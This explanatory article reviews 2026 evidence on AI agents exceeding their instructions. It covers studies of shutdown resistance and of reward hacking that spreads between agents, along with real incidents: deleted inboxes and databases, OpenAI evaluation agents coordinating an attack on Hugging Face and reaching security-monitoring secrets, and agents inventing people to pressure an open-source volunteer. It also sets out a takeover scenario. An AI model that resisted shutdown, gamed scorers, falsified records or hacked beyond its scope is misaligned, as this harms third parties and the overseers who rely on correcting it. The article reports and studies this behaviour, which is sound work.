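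Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in each of the 24 configurations, and the agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of the 720 combinations of task and configuration. If every run had carried an independent 19% chance of overstepping, the figure would have been about 47%. Assuming the 30 tasks were typical, an agent therefore tends to overstep on the same tasks each time. A builder who tests the right task is quite likely to find the problem, but still has to think of that task.

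### How much depends on the situation

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) built their tests from ordinary work instead of known failures. They took 100 recorded coding sessions from a public collection, cut each one at a natural point, and had an AI model play the user from there. Each continuation set up one of three situations. In the first, the user asked questions, such as why some code was slow, but never requested a change. In the second, the agent needed to edit a locked file. In the third, the agent's login failed while a colleague's login was stored in a nearby file.

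In one test, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra produced 900 continuations of situations that invited an agent to overstep. Most continuations showed mild overstepping or none. On a scale from 1 to 10, the models' average scores were between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven in ten continuations got the lowest possible score. But how often the agents committed the specific overstep each situation invited varied from 1% to 94%. They used a colleague's login, for example, in only 1 to 6 sessions out of 100. The situation affected the results more than the choice of model did, so there is no single rate at which agents overstep.

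Explicit prohibitions help with some models but not all. When Lim and Neo added a written rule against bypassing file locks, two of the models stopped entirely, but Kimi K3 continued. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) introduced a larger test of harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, that an agent could complete without doing anything extra. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey that covers this test, reports that removing the sentence stating what the user had authorised raised the rate of unrequested actions by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 0.0% to 17.1%.

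The survey suggests that the agent was responding to the sentence and had not inferred the limits from the task. If so, the agent is easy to control when someone has written the limit down. But users rarely list everything that is off limits, for the same reasons that contracts have gaps.

More capable agents do not always overstep more. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) gave agents 30 computer security tasks whose goals they could reach only by going outside the stated scope. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ability, measured without the scope limit, and 35.6 points higher on keeping to the limit. The more capable model defied its instructions less, although Wiener expected defiance to become more possible as machines gained independence. This compares only two models, both from Anthropic, and differences in their training may explain the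 result.

### Do agents resist shutdown?

The best-known tests of whether models resist shutdown come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Palisade's researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and the models ran a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

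The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that the whole study included more than 100,000 runs and that some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time.

How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on their instructions. When the user's message told them to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the message explained that this applied even if shutdown interrupted the task, and it fell to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. *The Law of Stop* reports that most models became more likely to resist when the researchers put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to outrank the user's messages.

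Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that the models were confused about which instruction came first. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and reported the results in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. Each row below covers 1,000 runs:

| What the researchers told or asked the model | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
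| Solve the problems, with no advance word about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Put shutdown before all other instructions, and keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shut down after handing in the answers | 100% |

The 7% comes from a strict measure that counted even saving work before complying as a failure, so it is not comparable with Palisade's figures. Under the third and fourth sets of instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs.

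The threat of replacement did not make Gemini resist more, and finishing the maths made it willing to stop, which does not fit a survival motive. Its written reasoning suggests that it may instead have been unsure whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge, a possibility it raised in 89% of the runs where it failed to comply despite the advance instruction. By the calculation that engineers use for test kilometres, 1,000 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%, but only for that exact test.

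Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed the models wanted to survive. They too thought the models resisted mainly to finish the task. They added that some of the models they tested still resisted shutdown when told to give it priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's clarified instructions and found them less effective than their own, which shows how much the exact wording affects the results.

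The remaining disagreement is about what the result means. A critic in the comments on the Google DeepMind post argued that a model that avoids shutdown because it would interfere with its task is doing just what theorists had predicted. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, resists being switched off only because its goal is to win at chess. The critic also doubted that builders could keep adding an instruction against each unwanted behaviour. A member of the team replied that a goal from the user's instructions is much less worrying than one that persists across tasks, because a builder can tell the model that other instructions come first.

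The motive makes little difference to Wiener's argument, because an agent that disables a shutdown script to finish some maths problems has still made it harder for its user to correct it. The motive does matter for the remedy, and the reanalysis is encouraging because a clear instruction was enough to prevent the behaviour. But, as with other gaps in instructions, a builder has to notice the conflict before fixing it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept this, and describe the danger as accidents that neither the user nor the model intended.

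Thorstad is more sceptical of conclusions about catastrophe. He points out that Palisade studied one task with nothing serious at stake, and that the resistance that continued despite clear instructions came mostly from Grok 4. He is right that the study is weak evidence of how a system would behave if its actions threatened humanity, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on a threat of that size.

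### Shutdown tests on 2026 models

Newer models mostly obey requests to stop when they can check who is asking. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted such requests into recordings of agents at work, at different points and in six wordings. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, carry on, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator. In 63,000 tests on seven models, agents failed to comply in 0.8% of responses on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions.

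In earlier runs without the signature check, most models did worse. Biyani and colleagues also tried hiding a false request to stop in the files and data that the agent was reading, in which case the right response was to carry on. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the set of tasks with the most failures:

| Model | Failed to stop, with a signature check | Failed to stop, without one | Stopped for a false request |
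|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, a high failure rate doesn't necessarily indicate defiance. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests, but it also ignored all but one of the false ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for nearly all requests, genuine or false, so an attacker could have halted its work by planting a line of text. An agent needs some way to tell its operator from an impostor before it can obey only the operator.

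Doubt about who was asking doesn't explain all the failures. In the developers' sessions, 61% of noncompliant responses came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because its work was "complete and unsubmitted". In another test, it received a message warning that its computing budget was nearly used up and instructing it to stop immediately. It responded by hurrying to apply a fix before the budget ran out.

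These tests measure only how an agent responds once a request arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score. The tests also cover only goals that come from the task, and a system that had acquired an unwanted goal in training might resist more. The low rates are encouraging for requests to interrupt ordinary work, but they don't rule out the worst case in the theory, a system that plans ahead to avoid correction.

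### Cheating that spreads between agents

These agents all worked alone, but companies increasingly use teams of agents that build on each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on whether cheating by one agent leads others to cheat. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, as Robert Feldt's evolved braking programs did.

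Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. The agent's instructions were not to tailor its code to the tests, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. It could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed one test or by reporting the fault. It cheated if it wrote code that gave the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

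When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, which marked a submission as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

Agents could copy a teammate's cheat because it seems to have approval or because it shows them how to pass the test. Vaid tested these explanations separately by changing the label on identical code. 96% of agents copied the cheat when the record showed it as accepted, and 68% still did when the record had an extra line about an audit that reversed the decision and penalised the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too.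 Approval increases copying, but agents can also learn the method from a cheat that was caught.

Some agents also cheated without an example to copy. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading a sentence that said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had neither that sentence nor earlier submissions to read. The sentence did not give permission to cheat, and a manager might well have included it as harmless information.

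Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Nobody labelled any code as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. But in a separate experiment with teams, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning if the cheat was already labelled as accepted in the record, compared with 20% if it had no label.

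The evidence is mixed on how far the habit of cheating lasts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. Most of that difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

A builder who tested one agent at a time would have measured 7% and badly underestimated what a team would do. This supports the first half of premise 3, since the builder could know each agent well and still be surprised by the group. But the cause was easy to find once somebody looked, and Vaid suggests the simple precaution of marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

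Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. This is evidence that not every agent with the opportunity to cheat will do so. It doesn't establish which developer's models are safest, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

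### What "weakly plausible" means

Evidence that agents break rules in tests is not enough to show that people could lose control of them. To judge how close it comes, Uuk and colleagues graded their 19 studies on eight properties that writers about loss of control consider necessary for it. Three are goal misgeneralisation, reward hacking and self-preservation. The others are the system's agency (pursuing goals independently), autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself), persuasion, situational awareness (knowing what it is and what circumstances it is in) and strategic deception.

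For each study, three raters judged whether the test measured the property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result was likely to hold outside the laboratory. They marked each of these as reasonable, a reason for caution, or insufficient. A single "insufficient" made the study's evidence speculative. If most marks were cautious, the property was rated weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on the direction of the result. If most were reasonable, it could be rated highly plausible or highly implausible. Uuk and colleagues then combined the studies of each property.

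Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. Autonomous replication was rated speculative because two studies had conflicting results, and situational awareness was rated weakly implausible. No study got a reasonable rating for how well its findings would hold outside the laboratory. The studies of self-preservation, for instance, relied on contrived crises, and in one of them the model could protect its goal only by acting harmfully.

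"Weakly plausible" therefore means that there is some evidence for a property, but with serious limitations. It is not a probability. A model might deceive people very often and still get this grade if the only tests for deception were artificial. Uuk and colleagues didn't combine the eight grades into a figure for loss of control, because nobody knows whether the properties together would be enough to cause it or how they would interact. Their description of loss of control itself as weakly plausible summarises the state of the evidence.

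The grades depend partly on how strict the raters are. With stricter marking, only strategic deception would still be rated weakly plausible, while with more generous marking, both deception and agency would be rated highly plausible. Uuk and colleagues also gave priority to influential studies, which probably favours striking results over uneventful ones, but they point out that the grades were still low.

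The review stops at mid-2025, so it leaves out all the tests of 2026 models described here. Its main complaint does not apply to some of them. For example, a judge model could not reliably tell Lim and Neo's continuations from the real sessions they came from. But the realistic tests mostly cover mild overstepping and ordinary requests to stop, not the more dangerous properties on the list.

Uuk and colleagues doubt that anyone could responsibly produce equally realistic evidence for the most dangerous properties. Testing whether a system can copy itself across the internet and evade capture would require letting it try. The evidence might therefore remain weak even as systems became more dangerous. They recommend continued monitoring and better tests rather than dismissing the risk because of a low grade.

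## What has happened when agents exceeded their instructions in the real world?

In ordinary use, people connect agents to real inboxes and databases, so an agent that oversteps can do real damage.

### Two deletions

In February 2026, an agent deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, after she had told it to wait. It ran on OpenClaw, a program that gives a personal AI agent access to its user's accounts. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent began deleting messages in bulk and that repeated commands to stop did not halt it. In April, a coding agent in the code editor Cursor took roughly nine seconds to delete the live database that the software company PocketOS ran its service on, along with the backups.

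In both cases people failed to stop the harm in time (the second half of premise 3), but for different reasons. Yue could see what was happening and had time to object, but her commands had no effect. At PocketOS, a person could hardly have objected in time, because it takes longer than nine seconds to read what an agent is doing and decide it is wrong. Wiener worried about this difference between human and machine speed, although the bottle factory in his example took six months to ruin its owner. PocketOS also lost its backups, which made the deletion harder to undo.

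Neither agent needed much ability to do this, because deleting things is easy for a computer. They caused damage because of what they had access to. The same was true in 2025 of Kiro, an Amazon agent assigned to fix a bug. Wang and colleagues report that Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took one of Amazon's cloud services offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

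### What complaints can show

A few striking cases don't tell us how often agents overstep. Two large collections of reported failures, published in October and November 2026, seem to offer an answer. For one of them, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for accounts of agents that had handled a task in ways the user did not expect. An AI classifier found 6,623 such failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories. Five of these bear on whether agents keep to their instructions:

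| What the agent did, according to the user | Reports |
|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 |
| Acted outside the scope of the task | 498 |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 |
| Bypassed or disabled a security control | 88 |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 |

Reports of agents exceeding their scope or failing to ask outnumber reports of agents asking too often by more than nine to one. This ratio doesn't show how often each failure happens, because an unnecessary question takes the user only a few seconds and few people would write a post about it. Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users, who rated their seriousness on a scale from 1 to 5. Needless questions were rated 1.9, and bypassing security controls was rated 4.2.

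The number of reports depends on four things:

reports = tasks × share in which the agent oversteps × share of those that users notice × share of those that users report

Suppose agents carry out 10 million tasks in a month and overstep their instructions in one task in 1,000. If users notice half of these cases and post about one in 50 of those they notice, there will be 100 posts. There will also be 100 posts if agents overstep in one task in 100 and users still notice half the cases but post about only one in 500 of those. We therefore can't tell from the posts alone whether agents overstep in 0.1% or 1% of tasks.

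Mittal and colleagues tested how well the posts reflect experience by asking the 73 users which failures had happened to them. Each user considered five of the categories. The ranking by number of Reddit reports was almost unrelated to the ranking by users' experience, with a correlation of 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement. For example, 13 of the 16 people who considered excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but it made up only 1.3% of the Reddit reports. Users also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. If they are right, complaints will undercount those failures.

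One trend in the posts is mildly encouraging. The share of failures that consisted of ignoring instructions, departing from an agreed plan or planning badly fell from 31% to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions and that people then gave them longer jobs, which created more chances to waste time and money. But the share could have fallen only because other complaints grew.

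Wang and colleagues made the other collection from two public databases of AI incidents. They kept 695 incidents in which a deployed system had failed the people using or encountering it, and found that in 261 of them the system had gone beyond what the user had delegated. Their definition is broad enough to include both an agent that responded to a volunteer's rejection of its code by publishing a post accusing the volunteer of discrimination, and an image editor that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional photograph.

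The databases have no category for agents that ask too often. They collect cases that caused harm or controversy, and a needless question rarely causes either. The databases therefore can't show whether agents ask too much or too little.

The incident data also can't test Wiener's idea that more independence brings more possible defiance. Wang and colleagues separated incidents in which a person took part in each of the system's contributions from those in which the system took the lead. Going beyond what the user had delegated accounts for 170 of the 453 incidents in the first group and 91 of the 242 in the second, which is 38% of each. These are shares of recorded failures, and nobody knows how many tasks of either kind went well, so the equal percentages don't show whether independence makes a system more likely to exceed its instructions.

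### A record month

In August 2026, the Guardian reported a sharp rise in incidents of AI systems escaping their users' control, lying and ignoring instructions. The figures came from the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, with British government funding. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost double June's total. Eastern Eye (2026) puts the total for the year at more than 1,600.

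The Observatory finds incidents in posts on the social network X. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) introduced this method in *Scheming in the wild* because laboratory tests may produce behaviour that never occurs in real use, and because they wanted to detect incidents as they happen. They were looking for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people intend.

According to Eastern Eye, the Observatory believes its figures underestimate the problem, since somebody has to notice an incident, think it significant and post about it. The total is probably too low, but that doesn't make the rise more reliable. The count would also double if twice as many developers used agents, or if news about misbehaving agents made people twice as likely to post. Most of the year's cases came from software developers, so we can learn little from the figures about people who use agents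 for other work. The count is more useful as a warning, since a sudden jump is a reason to investigate what has changed.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, contains 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR scores each one for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope and for what it did to avoid detection. In 25 of them, the agent did both. METR chose clear cases, so that proportion doesn't apply to oversteps in general, but the incidents do show that the combination occurs outside experiments designed to produce it.

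### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident of 2026 occurred in July, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

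OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of computer security tasks. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions permitted only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. But ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30% to 40% of the tasks, nobody could reach the flag that way. Wijk and colleagues explain that this was unintentional, because it is not always easy to tell whether a flaw can be exploited.

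OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but starting on 8 July, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Agents with impossible tasks usually took the lead, because they had started looking for ways to cheat. About 700 agents later joined the attack, and by 12 July they had reached private database records and private code at Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

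Most of the agents attacked Hugging Face in the hope of learning how to fool an automated scorer, not to steal answers. Within hours they had already worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they expected the scorer to examine how they had obtained each flag and reject any obtained the wrong way. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

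Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but did not have time to check the labels carefully. By these labels, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 66 had a more general interest in credentials or computing infrastructure that the group could share. This fits the theory that access and resources are useful for almost any goal.

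The theory's other main prediction, that agents will protect themselves, was less accurate. Several agents agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. Some of them reasoned that they had little chance of passing anyway, so they were giving up less than it might seem, but the agents' behaviour still doesn't look like an effort to survive.

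The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was meant to be part of the exercise. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Some agents also raised ethical objections, but these rarely changed what they did. One judged the activity malicious and declined to take part. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using the access it had. A third asked the other agents to consent to its emailing a researcher for access to some data, and dropped the idea when one replied that this would be manipulating a real person. No agent told a human what was happening, and the investigators found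 only three to six that considered it. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in falsifying records of their work, apparently to deceive the automated scorer rather than people.

Other agents' behaviour seems to have strongly influenced whether an agent joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on their message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% joined in. This resembles Vaid's experiments, in which few agents cheated alone but nearly all did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigators did not pursue this.

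OpenAI had some warning. In late June, agents had gained administrator access to one of its internal systems and were already leaving messages for one another. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July, after which OpenAI paused several evaluations, fixed the weakness it had found and restarted experiments on 7 July. It did not foresee a campaign by hundreds of agents, but it knew before the restart that agents had broken into one of its own systems, so premise 3 fits this case less well than the scale of the attack suggests.

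People could still stop the agents. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside them ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### How far the investigation can be trusted

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They disclose that OpenAI set the dates and that the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They stand by those conclusions, but admit that their wish not to discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

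Wijk and colleagues could not question the research model behind most of the attack. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers found that their AI agents made a number of errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The report may therefore make the attackers' reasoning seem sounder, or their coordination more impressive, than it was.

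These weaknesses affect the detailed claims, such as the breakdown of motives, more than the main ones. Judging whether an agent knew that the attack was out of scope requires interpretation, but the investigators quote enough of the agents' own words to make a good case. They counted the agents in contact using stored messages and transcripts. To check how complete these records were, they took 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

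The investigation did not cover how this behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Anyone who wants to know whether to expect more such attacks would need those answers.

### Unsanctioned actions in a government test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber security challenge on simulated networks, using seven models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the real internet against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs.

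In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It invented several people and used them to pressure one of the project's volunteers to approve the code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm, but it says that several came close and that avoiding harm depended on someone being alert.

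Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, so these figures don't mean that Mythos 5 has a 21% chance of behaving this way.

AISI had made much of this possible. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI says this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its builder intends. It was relying on the models to fill a gap in their instructions, as an employer relies on a contractor to know without being told that the job does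 not include deceiving strangers.

AISI was able to shut the runs down, but it took three days to notice that it needed to. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on the morning of the 28th. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. Wiener's comparison with the patient who receives no signals from his limbs applies well here, because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran, though it is now building one.

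Most of this account comes from AISI itself. AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American, but it has published a technical report and was arranging an independent review by METR.

### Poor tasks or disregarded limits?

There are two ways to read these incidents. On one reading, the agents understood the limits of their tasks and went past them because doing so seemed to help. On the other, people set tasks that couldn't be done, gave agents more access than they needed, and left out instructions that would have prevented the trouble. The two July incidents differ on most of the points that matter:

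| | Hugging Face | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Could the agents complete the task as intended? | Often not | Yes, though faulty instructions in some runs suggested otherwise |
| Did the instructions restrict the method? | Yes | They did not rule out targeting real people |
| Did the testers allow open internet access? | No, the agents found their own way to it | Yes |
| Did the agents recognise the limits? | Often | Unclear |

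The second reading explains well how the trouble started. The Hugging Face attack began with attempts to pass tasks that nobody could pass honestly. AISI also thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions, and that its agents could not have reached anybody without internet access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) stresses that nobody had specifically authorised the agents' actions in the summer's incidents. That is true, but at AISI nobody had specifically forbidden them either.

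But gaps in the instructions can't explain the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' instructions limited them to one flaw in one program, and many agents repeated this limit in their reasoning before they exceeded it. Gaps also can't explain what happened to Yue, who had told her agent to wait and then told it several times to stop. Impossible tasks don't fully explain the agents' behavior at AISI, because some agents behaved the same way in runs where they had all the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

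The agent that declined to join the attack is also evidence against blaming the circumstances alone, because it had seen what the others were doing and stopped. An agent given an impossible task can also do the obvious honest thing and report that it can't be done. Builders and users can't promise to set only possible tasks, because people at work often ask for things without knowing whether they are feasible.

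We also can't tell how common the bad response was, because the investigation covered only agents that had used the message board. About 1,200 agents appeared there. If a third of the tasks were impossible and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, several thousand must have faced an impossible task. Those that never used the board may have given up honestly or cheated alone.

The two readings are therefore compatible, because the incidents seem to have needed both people's mistakes and agents that didn't treat the limits as binding. Without the impossible tasks and wide access, the agents would have had less reason or less opportunity to overstep. If the agents had treated the limits as binding, the mistakes would have led to a low score and perhaps a complaint about the test. The people's mistakes are easier to correct, and AISI has begun to check that its tasks are solvable and to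 restrict internet access. But stopping there would be risky, because safety would then depend on nobody making such a mistake again.

At Hugging Face, agents acted beyond their instructions, did harm, went unstopped for several days and could reach another company's private data, so all four premises of the argument were nearly true of the same actions. The weakest premise is that the builder could not have foreseen or stopped them. OpenAI had seen warning signs, and closer monitoring would very likely have caught 70,000 messages. Whether the harm fell on the builder is a separate question.

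### Had the agents gone rogue?

News coverage of the incidents often called the agents "rogue". Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, doesn't base her argument on that word, but her conclusion is also alarming. Until early 2026, the typical known case of cheating was a single agent that altered a test or looked up the answers. Speaking for herself, Cotra judged that the attack on Hugging Face was more than halfway from such cases to a full takeover by AI.

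She reasons that another jump of the same size in the agents' number, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead them to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She expects them to be capable of this within about six months. The hidden group could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models until it controlled how the company built its AI. If governments and armed forces had come to depend on that AI, the group could gain control of much else through the company. She grants that the agents in July were not trying hard to hide from people, but she worries that they could have done so and that the next such group may leave no clear warning.

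In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, "great for clickbait headlines", that hides more important issues. He still takes the incidents seriously, and finds it worrying, for example, that OpenAI agents in another case took over an old German wiki to exchange messages and posed as one of its administrators. But his own description is also a little too dramatic, since he counts the AISI incident among cases of agents evading containment. AISI says its agents did not break out of their test environment, because it had given them internet access from the start.

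Cotra's view better explains how the agents behaved after the attack began. They organised hundreds of other agents over several days, carried on after noting that they were out of bounds, and never alerted a person. Impossible tasks explain why an agent would look for a way to cheat, but not why many did work that helped only other agents. Her view also gives due weight to how much the agents achieved together that none could have done alone.

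Moody's objection fits what is known about the agents' aims. As far as anyone has found, they were trying to pass a task OpenAI had set them, and they attacked another company because they were mistaken about how OpenAI would mark it. Samuel would have called this a subsidiary intention. Nothing in the investigation suggests that the agents were trying to control OpenAI or to keep running after the test. Cotra's forecast requires agents with longer-lasting aims, and she has to assume that the next jump will bring them. Her estimate of "more than halfway" to a takeover is also a judgment, since nobody has a way to measure the distance.

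Much of the disagreement over the word "rogue" comes from its two meanings. It can mean acting without authority, like a rogue trader who breaks the bank's rules but may still be trying to make money for the bank. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were rogue in this sense, and "unauthorised" is a less dramatic word for it. People also use "rogue" for a machine that has turned against its makers and pursues its own purposes, and there is no good evidence of that in either July incident. Even the weaker sense is hard to apply with confidence at AISI, because it has not established how far the agent thought it was acting in a fictional test, or when the agent understood that the people it was deceiving were real.

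## Who is harmed, the builders or other people?

Wiener's argument also depends on the unstated premise that the builder is among those harmed. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they also broke into OpenAI.

### What builders lost in 2026

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report on the break-in. On 19 July, agents used a recently disclosed flaw to take over a machine that their test environment ran on. They then gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, the passwords and keys that programs use to log in to one another. The agents had also reached part of the system meant to detect them, since some of the secrets belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

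On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not find evidence that its own agents were the attackers until three days later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The precautions that followed probably cost more than the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold, and delayed the release of its next model, Astra. Its new monitoring system uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

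A second pause came in September. An agent in a training run was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September, the day of the incident, to 1 October. The decision to halt everything seems to have come several days after the incident, since *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places it hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September.

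Builders also face investigations. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had begun an industry-wide inquiry and planned to compel executives to testify. The agency confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Alabama's attorney general has also subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked it to preserve documents. Any claim for damages over the July attack might be small, since MLex (2026) reports the view that there was no "obviously significant" damage beyond the time Hugging Face spent investigating and making repairs.

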